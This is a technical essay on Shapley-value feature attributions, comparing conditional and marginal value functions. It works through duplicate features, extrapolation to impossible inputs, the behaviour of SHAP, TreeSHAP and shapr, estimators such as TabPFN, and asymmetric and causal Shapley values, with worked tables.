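The experiment also shows the main drawback of the information view, which Kumar and colleagues emphasize in their criticism of Shapley explanations. Conditional scores depend on which features are on the list, and the model does not determine that list. If a researcher added trouser size to the explanation of the mortality model, it too would probably receive credit, because it is closely related to waist size.

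The earlier coin examples showed that a copy can change the score of an unrelated feature. The effect is larger when neither coin is informative alone. Let A and B be independent fair coins with values 1 and −1, and let the model output their product, f = A·B. The average output is 0. When A = B = 1, the model outputs 1. Knowing only one coin leaves the expected output at 0, because the other is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The whole contribution of 1 therefore goes to whichever coin is added second, and averaging over the two orders gives each coin 1/2.

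Now add C, an exact copy of B that the model ignores. Under the conditional rule, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so the expected output rises to 1 as soon as A and either copy are known. The contributions in the six orders are:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The four orders that start with B or C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

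A's score has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, and B's has fallen from 1/2 to 1/6. B and C together get only 1/3. Under the marginal rule, C is a null player, so the scores remain 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

More copies increase the imbalance. If the list contains k identical versions of B, A gets all the credit unless it joins first, so its score is k/(k + 1). With nine versions, A gets 0.9 and each version of B gets about 0.01. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that A matters far more, even though the model treats A and B alike and both have the value 1.

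The marginal rule avoids this problem only as long as the model ignores the copy. Since B and C are always equal, a developer could write the same model in several ways without changing a single prediction on real data. For the case A = B = C = 1, the attributions of A, B and C are:

| Formula | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| A·B | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A·C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
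| A·(B + C)/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| A·max(B, C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the last row, max(B, C) is the larger of B and C. Once either copy is known to be 1, the larger value is 1 regardless of the other copy. The marginal rule therefore produces the same game as the conditional rule, and A again gets 2/3.

Frye and colleagues argue that conditional scores are the same for all formulas that make the same predictions for real cases, as long as the list of features is fixed. But those scores can change when an unused column is added to the list. Adding the column doesn't affect marginal scores, though these can differ between formulas that make the same predictions for real cases. So neither rule gives scores that depend only on those predictions.

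### Choosing the list by the question

A defender of conditional scores can reply that the list of features depends on the question. If a doctor asks how the mortality model turns the information in its inputs into a prediction, the list contains the four inputs. If she asks what she can learn about the prediction from BMI, BMI belongs on the list as well. On this view, the two sets of scores are answers to different questions, so they do not contradict each other.

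This reply works for the mortality experiment but does not settle every case. Kumar and colleagues object that it is often unclear whether two related features should count as one player or two. In the census data, both education columns are inputs, so a list of all inputs contains education twice. If the developer had deleted one column before training, the list would contain education once. That deletion can change the scores of the other features, even though the question is still which inputs carry the information.

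Kumar and colleagues also consider a sensitive feature B and an innocuous feature C that matches it perfectly. In the coin example, a fairness audit that lists only A and B gives B a score of 1/2, and one that also lists C gives B 1/6. A company that chose the list after seeing the scores could make B look less important without changing the model. Setting the list in advance and publishing it with the scores would prevent this manipulation, but it would not show that one list is more correct than the other.

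### Scoring groups of features

Another reply is to score related features as a group, though the result depends on when they are grouped. Adding the scores of B and C after the calculation gives 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 that B had alone. If B and C instead join each coalition together as a single player, the game again has two players, and A and the pair each get 1/2. Adding more copies to the group doesn't change these scores.

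Grouping works less well when features are imperfect copies. Adding BMI to a group that contains the waist can still change the scores if BMI carries information about age or blood pressure that the waist does not. Someone also has to decide how strong a correlation must be to group two features, and the scores depend on that choice. If the threshold is low, a chain of correlations may put most features into one group, which then receives nearly all the credit.

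Grouping also loses the detail that may have prompted the question. A patient cannot learn from a score for "waist and BMI" how much his BMI reveals. Adler and colleagues object similarly to removing race and postcode together in the redlining case. The combined effect includes information in the postcode that is relevant to the loan but unrelated to race. It also misses any influence race has through features outside the group.

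## What goes wrong when a model is tested on feature combinations that never occur?

The marginal value function stops an unused copy from changing the other features' scores, but it does so by running the model on inputs that combine values from different cases. If the features are dependent, many of these inputs are rare or impossible. The model's outputs for them can dominate an attribution even though there are no real cases to check those outputs against.

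### How impossible inputs arise

Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driver's licence. To explain the prediction for someone with a licence, the marginal rule pairs the licence with ages from the whole population, including ages under 16. Shuffling one feature's values across cases also creates combinations that never occur. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses sex produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

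If a developer computes one feature from others, almost every mixed input is impossible. Kumar and colleagues consider two normally distributed features, X_1 and X_2, and a third that is their product, X_3 = X_1·X_2. Suppose the case being explained is (1, 2, 2). When the first two features are known, the marginal rule keeps 1 and 2 but draws X_3 from other cases, so it might run the model on (1, 2, −0.7). No case can have these values, because 1 times 2 is 2. Six of the eight coalition values come from impossible inputs like this one. The exceptions are the empty coalition, which uses complete rows, and the full coalition, which uses the case itself. The developer can avoid impossible products by explaining the model as a function of X_1 and X_2 alone and recomputing the product each time, but then X_3 gets no score of its own.

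Drawing each absent feature separately, as Datta and colleagues do, creates impossible inputs even more often. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this drawback, yet the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

### Three models with the same predictions

Let X_1 and X_2 again be the two binary features that are always equal. Consider the models x_1, x_2 and x_1 + 1000(x_1 − x_2). Since x_1 − x_2 is zero in every real case, all three output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). They differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. The attributions are for the case (1, 1).

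| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x_1 + 1000(x_1 − x_2) | 1001 | −1000 | 500.5, −500 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the third model, the average prediction is 0.5. If x_1 = 1 is known, the marginal rule draws x_2 = 1 half of the time, which gives an output of 1, and x_2 = 0 the other half, which gives 1001. The expected output rises to 501, so x_1 contributes 500.5. Also fixing x_2 = 1 lowers the output to 1, so x_2 contributes −500. The order doesn't affect these contributions because the model is linear. The conditional game is the same for all three models, as it is for any formulas that agree on every real case.

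If we replace 1000 with any other number c, the marginal attributions are (1 + c)/2 and −c/2. So any two numbers that add up to 0.5 are the marginal attributions of some model that makes the same predictions on all real data.

More data of the same kind cannot show which of these models is right. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a model that matches the true function on all real data, and so has no training or test error, but whose marginal attributions can still differ drastically from those of the true function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shares the concern that a model's behaviour outside the data can make its marginal explanations misleading.

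When two features are perfect copies, only the model's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) can show which copy it uses. Saying that the model uses one copy is therefore a claim about how its formula behaves on inputs outside the data support.

The learning algorithm, not the training data, determined this fact, and anyone with access to the program can check it. On these data, a linear regression that penalizes large squared coefficients divides the weight equally between the copies, while a decision tree splits on one copy and ignores the other.

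### Strong but imperfect correlation

When the correlation is imperfect, mixed inputs can occur but may be rare in the data. Suppose the two binary features agree in 90% of cases, as in an earlier example, and the combination (1, 0) makes up only 5% of the data. Once x_1 = 1 is known, the marginal rule evaluates the model on (1, 0) half the time. Errors on this combination have little effect on the model's average accuracy but can greatly change its attributions.

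Two linear models show how weakly the data can constrain the formula. Let X_1 and X_2 be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and compare the models x_1 and 2x_1 − x_2. Their predictions differ by x_1 − x_2, which has a standard deviation of only 0.14. For the case (1, 1), both models predict 1, and the attributions are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 |
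| 2x_1 − x_2 | 2, −1 | 0.515, 0.485 |

Choosing between these formulas takes a lot of data if the outcome is noisy. In an ordinary regression on both features, the correlation makes the standard error of each coefficient about seven times as large.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues analyse the general case of this instability in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). They measure the distance between two models by the mean squared difference between their predictions on real data. If this distance is small, the models' conditional attributions are also close, but their marginal attributions may not be close if the features are dependent. When one feature is a perfect copy of another, as in the three-model example, the distance can be zero while the marginal attributions differ.

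The instability matters to companies that retrain their models regularly. American lenders, for instance, must explain why they reject credit applications. A lender that relied on marginal attributions could give an applicant different reasons after retraining, even if the new model made almost the same predictions.

### Experiments on extrapolation

The three models were constructed to disagree outside the data, so they do not show what ordinary learning algorithms do there. Hooker and colleagues investigated this with permutation importance, which, like the marginal rule, runs a model on mixed inputs. In their main simulation, the outcome was

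y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0·x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_10 + noise

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except for x_1 and x_2, whose correlation the researchers set to either 0 or 0.9. They trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

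For the true function, permutation importance depends only on each feature's coefficient and variance, whatever the correlations. The first five features should therefore tie, and x_9 should rank above them. When x_1 and x_2 were independent, all three learning methods ranked the features correctly. When their correlation was 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked x_1 and x_2 above x_3, x_4 and x_5, and often above x_9.

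More data did not always correct the ranking. In a second simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 to 0.8 and tried sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. When the correlation was weak, the two features ranked too high in small samples, but the error disappeared in larger ones. When it was strong, the error shrank but persisted. With rank 1 as the least important feature, x_1 and x_2 should have averaged 4, but at strong correlations their average never fell below 5.

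To find the cause, the researchers trained random forests on 200 cases in which the outcome was x_1 plus noise. A second feature, x_2, did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x_1. If we plot x_2 against x_1, the cases lie near the diagonal of a square. Shuffling x_2 spreads them over the whole square.

A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. The corner where x_1 is high and x_2 is low contains almost no cases, so the rectangle covering it has to include cases from elsewhere. In some trees these are cases where both features are high, which gives the correct high prediction, but in others both features are low and the prediction is far too low. The forest averages these trees, so its output in this corner depends on x_2. Shuffling x_2 therefore changes the forest's predictions and makes x_2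 look more important to the outcome than it is.

When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the diagonal than near it. This variation can also make a feature look important.

In these experiments, permutation scores misrepresented the relationship that generated the data. They may still have described the trained models accurately, since a forest whose trees split on x_2 does use x_2. Hooker and colleagues distinguish their aim, learning about the true relationship, from a "model audit" that only summarizes how a given model behaves.

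Their test on real data, which predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, is harder to interpret. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and kept the original forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Extrapolation could explain the difference, but so could redundancy, which lowers a feature's score after retraining.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation and found a smaller problem. At a correlation of 0.9, only the random forest gave x_1 and x_2 more importance than when they were independent. The neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features, so the distortion Hooker and colleagues found in their networks does not occur in every network.

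Borgonovo and colleagues take the conditional permutation importance of x_1, 0.033, as its correct score. Under ordinary shuffling, x_1 scores 0.167 even when the true function is used in place of the forest. These scores differ because the two measures are defined differently, so only the amount by which the forest's score exceeds 0.167 is evidence of extrapolation error.

Their analysis of Boston house prices contains a more extreme case. A linear regression with interaction terms explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. It predicted a price of $6,000 for one house with a market value of $8,800, but the SHAP value of the property-tax rate for this house was $448,000. To calculate that value, the software had run the model on mixed inputs, and one of the resulting predictions was about −$1 million. The house's SHAP values had to add up to about −$17,000, the difference between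 its predicted price and the average price of $22,500, so other features had very large negative values that offset the $448,000. The same cancellation occurs in the third of the three models above.

Extrapolation affected the random forest much less in the housing data. A forest cannot predict −1,000 for a house because it only averages prices from the training data. But the simulations showed that predictions within the normal range can still be wrong enough to change the ranking of features.

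### When behaviour outside the data matters

Some users, like the engineer repairing the clinic's software, need to know how the formula behaves when a correlation no longer holds. Kumar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that altering some of a case's features before running the model is "inherently misleading".

Suppose X_1 and X_2 are readings from two sensors that have always agreed. One day the second sensor fails and reports 0 while the first correctly reports 1. The model x_1 still outputs 1, the model x_2 outputs 0, and the third model outputs 1001. An engineer could have seen from the third model's marginal attributions, 500.5 and −500, that it depends on the sensors agreeing. The conditional attributions are 0.25 for each feature in all three models, so they don't reveal this dependence.

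A correlation can also weaken when people use a model in a new setting. Many athletes, for instance, have a high BMI but a small waist because muscle is heavy. If an insurer applies a mortality model to athletes, it matters which of the two measurements the model uses, even if the choice made little difference in the training data.

Rozenfeld considers the marginal approach sound in theory and attributes its difficulties to sparse data or to models that extrapolate poorly. He thinks analysts can often solve these practical problems, at least in part. His view is plausible for waist and BMI, because a developer can collect data on athletes and check the model's predictions for them. It is less convincing when one feature is the product of two others, because there is no real case against which to check the model's output for (1, 2, −0.7). Rozenfeld expects partial remedies even for impossible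 combinations but leaves them to later work. Someone debugging the program may still want to know its output for such an input, because a mistake in the code that computes the product could produce one.

Even for these users, a marginal attribution is an imprecise test because it averages over values from the whole population, while an engineer usually worries about particular failures. If a sensor might get stuck at 0, running the model with that reading tests the failure more directly.

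A marginal score also doesn't show how much of it comes from impossible inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted the predictions behind the score of 448, which made the implausible value of −1,000 easy to spot. A plot like this would not distinguish the models x_1 and x_2, because both output only 0 or 1, even on impossible inputs.

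## What do the common software tools compute?

Most users never choose between the two value functions themselves. They call a software package, and its method of filling in absent features determines whether an unused feature can receive credit. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular Python package SHAP computes mainly marginal scores, and the R package shapr estimates conditional ones. For a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses, the results are as follows:

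| Software | How it fills in absent features | Credit for the unused feature? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Kernel SHAP | From background cases, whatever the known values | No, apart from sampling error |
| SHAP, TreeSHAP with background data | From background cases, whatever the known values | No |
| SHAP, TreeSHAP without background data | By the share of training cases in each branch of a tree | Only if a tree splits on it |
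| shapr | From an estimate of their distribution given the known values | Yes |

### Kernel SHAP

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee replace the conditional expectation with the marginal one and then simplify it once more:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest])

The second simplification assumes that the model is linear and gives Baseline Shapley with the average case as the baseline. Only the expression on the left can credit a feature the model ignores.

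Kernel SHAP uses the middle expression. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a set of coalitions and write each one as a row of ones (known) and zeros (absent).
2. For each coalition, keep the known values, copy the absent ones from a background case, and run the model. Repeat this for many background cases and average the outputs to get v(S).
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from the ones and zeros. With n features, a coalition of size s gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

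If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

Step 3 works equally well with conditional values. In the earlier example of two identical binary features, the regression returns scores of 1/2 and 0 if step 2 supplies marginal values, and 1/4 and 1/4 if it supplies conditional values. So whether the paradox appears depends entirely on how step 2 fills in the absent features.

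With many features, Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions. If the model contains interactions, an unused feature can then get a small score by chance, but this score does not come from correlation in the data.

Researchers describe Kernel SHAP either by what it is meant to estimate or by what it computes. Aas, Jullum and Løland present it in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* as an attempt to estimate conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used SHAP's `KernelExplainer` to compute marginal values in their experiments and shapr to compute conditional ones.

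Lundberg and Lee's "missingness" axiom does not rule out the paradox either. It requires a score of zero only for a feature that is missing from the case being explained. The mortality records contain everyone's BMI, so the axiom does not require a zero score for BMI, even though the model ignores it.

### TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode

SHAP has a faster method, TreeSHAP, for decision trees and models that combine many trees. One of its two modes, the path-dependent mode, needs only the trained model, because each tree stores the number of training cases that went down each branch. As the algorithm moves down a tree, it follows the branch that fits the case whenever a split uses a known feature. When a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases in each branch.

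If no tree splits on a feature, that feature cannot change this calculation, so it gets an attribution of zero even if it is a perfect copy of a used feature. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the developers intended the path-dependent mode to estimate conditional values. The paper shows that, unless the features are independent, this mode estimates neither conditional nor marginal values, however large the training set. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg what the method assumes about the features, he replied that they follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

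A tree can also split on a feature that has no effect on its output. Let the outcome equal x_1, and let the binary features x_1 and x_2 agree in 90% of cases. One tree splits on x_1 and stops. Another splits on x_2 first and then on x_1 in both branches. Both trees output x_1 for every possible input, so x_2 is an unused feature in both. For the case (1, 1), the path-dependent scores are:

| Tree | v(x_1 known) | v(x_2 known) | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
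|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits on x_1 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Splits on x_2, then x_1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the second tree, knowing that x_2 = 1 leads the algorithm into a branch where 90% of the training cases have x_1 = 1. The scores in this row are the conditional attributions, so the paradox appears again. Such trees can easily occur in random forests, which consider only a random subset of features at each split. If half of a forest's trees have the first form and half have the second, x_2 gets a score of 0.1, although the forest's output does not depend on it.

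Filom and colleagues constructed a similar example in which the model uses both features. Their features lie between −1 and 1. The model outputs 2.03 if x_2 is negative. If x_2 is positive, it outputs 1 when x_1 is negative and 2 when x_1 is positive. The data are distributed as follows:

| | x_1 negative | x_1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| x_2 positive | 27% | 39% |
| x_2 negative | 33% | 1% |

Tree A splits on x_2 first and on x_1 only where x_2 is positive. Tree B splits on x_1 first and then on x_2 on both sides. They compute the same function. For a case with negative x_1 and positive x_2, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1.74, and these numbers give the following results:

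| Method | v(x_1 known) | v(x_2 known) | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The conditional row assumes that only the sign of one feature carries information about the other. In each tree, one of the two coalition values follows the marginal rule and the other follows the conditional rule. Tree A, for example, splits first on x_2. When x_2 is absent, the algorithm weights the two branches by their shares of all training cases, whatever the value of x_1, as the marginal rule would. When x_2 is known, the algorithm follows the upper branch, where the training counts reflect the dependence between the features.

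Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that a learning algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. After the first split, the average variance within the branches is 0.160 in tree A and 0.158 in tree B, counting only the variance that later splits can remove. Yet for 27% of all cases, the more important feature, judged by the size of its score, is x_1 in tree A and x_2 in tree B.

Deep SHAP, the SHAP method for neural networks, can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because it calculates scores layer by layer instead of for the network as a whole. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x_1·x_2·x_3 with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. If a network multiplies x_1 and x_2 first, Deep SHAP gives the inputs 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x_2 and x_3 first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Baseline Shapley, applied to the whole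 function, gives each input 1/3.

### Background data and default settings

TreeSHAP's other, interventional mode computes marginal values. It fills in absent features from a background dataset, so its scores depend only on the function the trees compute, not on how they are built. If the background data have the same distribution as the example above, both trees get the scores in the marginal row. A feature that doesn't affect the output gets a score of exactly zero, even with a single background case.

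The scores of used features depend on the background sample. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen cases and notes that running time grows in proportion to their number. The variance of the estimation error is inversely proportional to the sample size, according to Filom and colleagues. Going from 100 cases to 1,000 therefore takes about ten times as long and cuts the typical error to about a third.

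Filom and colleagues avoid this trade-off for models made of symmetric trees, such as those built by the CatBoost library. A symmetric tree uses the same feature and threshold for every split at a given depth, so a tree of depth six contains at most six different features. Their algorithm can then compute marginal values relative to the entire training set using just the number of training cases at the end of each path. It does this once for every path and stores the results in a table.

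The `feature_perturbation` option in SHAP's `TreeExplainer` sets the mode to "interventional", "tree_path_dependent" or "auto". Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto", which uses the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Leaving out the background data therefore changes the value function, but the software still calls the results SHAP values. The documentation for the option states that SHAP values "rely on conditional expectations", although the interventional mode computes marginal ones.

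In the Python package shap, `TreeExplainer` defaulted to the "interventional" mode before version 0.47. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* reported in 2022 that the software used this mode whenever the user supplied a reference dataset. Another Python package, shapiq, has a class with the same name, but it defaults to the path-dependent mode. Reproducing a published score for an unused feature therefore requires the package, its version, the mode and any reference dataset.

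### Estimating conditional values

To compute conditional scores, software has to estimate the expected output for every coalition. With ten features, there are 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, and the data may contain few or no cases that match on the known features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, compare several approaches:

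- Gaussian methods assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The means and covariances then determine the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, and the software draws values from it.
- Copula methods let each feature keep its own distribution, which may be skewed, and model only the dependence between features. A Gaussian copula converts each feature to a normal scale, draws values there and converts them back.
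- Empirical methods draw the absent values from training cases that resemble the case being explained. Kernel methods give more weight to cases that are more similar.
- Autoencoder methods train a neural network to generate plausible values for any set of absent features from the known ones.
- Regression methods skip the distribution of the features. They train a second model to predict f(x) from the features in S. The better this prediction, the closer it comes to v(S).

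The choice of method can create or remove the paradox. In the earlier example where X_2 is the square of X_1 and the model outputs x_2, the exact conditional attributions at x_1 = 2 are 1.5 for each feature. Because the correlation is zero, Gaussian and Gaussian copula methods both wrongly treat the features as independent, giving the unused X_1 a score of 0 and X_2 the full 3.

Regression can capture such relationships, but training a separate model for each coalition takes a lot of time. Olsen and Christensen reduce this time with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. This foundation model for tables can work on new datasets without further training. For each coalition, the software gives TabPFN the known columns and the explained model's outputs for the training cases, and TabPFN predicts the output for the new case.

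Olsen and Christensen first tested the methods on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional values. They used eight normally distributed features and a model with curved effects and interactions, trained on 1,000 cases. The Gaussian and related methods were the most accurate because their assumptions matched the data. Their accuracy fell markedly when they were tested on data from a skewed Burr distribution instead. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and also outperformed the autoencoder and other generative methods when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.5 or 0.9. The simulated model uses all eight features, so the experiment does not measure how accurately any method scores an unused one.

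For five real datasets, the researchers measured the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and each method's estimate of v(S). TabPFN had the lowest error on three of them. One of these three contains measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, and its continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89. With all eight features, the error was 9.14 when the researchers assumed independence (as the marginal rule does), 1.18 with the autoencoder and 1.14 with TabPFN. TabPFN's error was 3.3% lower than the autoencoder's, but this understates the gain in accuracy, because the known features do not determine the prediction and so even a perfect estimate of v(S) would have some error.

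The gain in speed was much larger. The autoencoder took about 12 hours on the abalone data and TabPFN about 4 minutes, although TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder on a CPU. On the other two datasets, the models being explained were tree-based, with outputs that change in jumps, and tree-based regression methods were slightly more accurate than TabPFN. On the larger of these datasets, with 14 features and 16,384 coalitions, TabPFN took three days to explain 162 predictions, while another method took 35 days.

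Olsen and Christensen also tried using the full table for every coalition and marking the absent columns as missing. This gave poor results, probably because TabPFN's training data contained few tables with whole columns missing. Adding examples with the same missing columns improved the results, but running TabPFN separately for each coalition was still better overall.

### Sparse data and the diabetes example

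One approach is to average the model's outputs over training cases that exactly match the known features. This requires no assumptions about the distribution, but it gives all of a case's features equal credit when no other training case shares any of its values.

In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example, the seven features that the model ignored received 70% of the total credit after the researchers added noise. The noise was too small to change the correlations noticeably, so the change in scores came from the loss of matching cases.

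The tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations that Sundararajan and Najmi also tried do not fully solve the problem. They trained the model on three quarters of the 442 patients, or about 330 people. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a patient with average values would have roughly this many matches:

| Known features | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26 | 52 |
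| Two | 2 | 8 |
| Three | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

Correlation between features raises the number of matching records, and unusual values lower it. With the smaller tolerance, adding almost any third feature leaves only the patient's own record, so v(S) becomes f(x) whether or not that feature carries information. A larger tolerance keeps more records but averages over people who differ more from the patient.

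Sparse data probably doesn't fully explain the seven scores. Olsen and Christensen used what appears to be the same diabetes dataset, which also has 442 cases and ten features. The average absolute correlation between its features is 0.35. For a different model they trained on these data, the error in predicting the output from partial information was 0.196 under the independence assumption and about 0.125 with TabPFN. The features therefore carry information about one another, and even an accurate conditional method would probably credit some of the seven.

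Adding a column of random numbers to the features being explained would help separate the two effects. The column carries no information about the patient, so any score it receives must come from the estimation method. If an unused blood measurement scored no higher than the random column over many patients, its score would not be evidence of a correlation with BMI or any other feature the model uses.

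## Can one method respect both the model and the correlations?

Several methods try to combine the strengths of the two value functions. Some use causal knowledge, some limit the influence of implausible inputs, and some score dependent features as a group. For single predictions, none of them both gives every unused feature its own score of zero and runs the model only on feature combinations that can occur. Proportional marginal effects come close, but they divide up variance over all cases instead of explaining single predictions, and they no longer give an unused feature a score of zero when it is an exact copy of another feature.

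### Restricting the order of arrival

The ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which features can join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user choose the weights. If w(π) is the weight of order π and the weights add up to 1, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all orders π of w(π) × [v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i)]

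They combine this formula with the conditional value function. Their main version gives equal weight to every order that puts known causes before their effects, and no weight to the others. A user who knows nothing about causes gets the ordinary conditional attributions.

These scores still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues object to symmetry because it gives redundant features equal credit, even when we know that one is the source of the other.

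In the example with two identical binary features, the model f(x) = x_1 and the case (1, 1), the first feature to join gets the entire 1/2. If X_1 causes X_2, X_1 must join first, and X_2, which the model doesn't use, gets zero. If X_2 causes X_1, the scores are reversed, and the unused feature gets all the credit. The model f(x) = x_2 has the same conditional values and would therefore produce the same scores, so an asymmetric score of zero is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

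An experiment with American census data shows how much the order can matter. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status had a higher marginal score than relationship, a feature with values such as "husband", but their conditional scores were equal because the two features are so closely related. Frye and colleagues then required age, sex, native country and race to join before all other features. Sex had a small conditional score but received the largest asymmetric score, about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy, because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

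In another experiment, a network recognized epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Ordinary marginal scores spread the importance over the whole second. When earlier steps had to be added before later ones, the resulting asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Frye and colleagues also trained separate networks on only the first few steps, and their accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores. Later steps therefore add little once the earlier ones are known. But the recordings are arbitrary snapshots of continuous activity, so the last 25 steps might have been just as informative, and they would probably get most of the credit if the order were reversed.

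### Intervening on the real features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep equal weights for all orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression, but their intervention changes only the numbers that the program receives. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the features in the world, where changing a feature also changes its effects but not its causes.

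The table gives the attributions of x_1 and x_2, in that order, for the model f(x) = x_1 and the case (1, 1).

| How the features are linked | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 causes X_2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| X_2 causes X_1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| A hidden common cause | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| Each influences the other | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In the causal column, setting X_1 to 1 always makes the output 1, so the scores depend on what happens when we set only X_2 to 1:

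- If X_1 causes X_2, changing X_2 does not affect X_1, which still equals 1 half of the time. The expected output stays at 1/2, and X_2 adds nothing in either order.
- If X_2 causes X_1, then X_1 becomes 1 too, and the expected output rises to 1. X_2 adds 1/2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, which averages to 1/4.
- With a hidden common cause, changing X_2 affects neither that cause nor X_1, so X_2 gets zero.
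- If the features influence each other, setting X_2 to 1 also makes X_1 equal to 1, and the credit is split.

In the last two rows, neither feature clearly comes first, so the asymmetric method allows both orders and gives the ordinary conditional scores. Heskes and colleagues criticize the method for crediting X_2 when only a hidden cause links the features, since changing X_2 would not change the output.

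The difference matters for the person with an average waist and a BMI two standard deviations above average. Suppose body fat affects both measurements and nothing else links them. For the model that reads only the waist, the asymmetric scores are −0.8 for the waist and +0.8 for BMI, the same as the conditional scores. The causal scores are both zero, the same as the marginal scores.

Heskes and colleagues prove that the causal value function includes both standard rules as special cases. It equals the marginal value function when hidden common causes produce all the dependence between the features, and the conditional value function when all the features influence one another.

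Rozenfeld uses a related result to argue against the conditional rule. For two features, the conditional attributions equal the average of the asymmetric attributions under the two opposite causal directions. In the table, (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) average to (1/4, 1/4). He concludes that the conditional rule treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other. However, the equality holds because a two-player Shapley value averages over two orders. Someone who uses conditional scores to measure information makes no causal claim, so Rozenfeld's criticism applies only to people who read the scores as causal effects.

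### Separating direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected output when feature i is set to its actual value and the distribution of the other absent features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change because setting feature i alters that distribution.

An unused feature always has a direct part of zero, since the model's output does not depend on it. In the example, when X_2 causes X_1, X_2's score of 1/4 is entirely indirect and X_1's is entirely direct. A reader who saw both parts could tell that X_2 affects the output only through other features.

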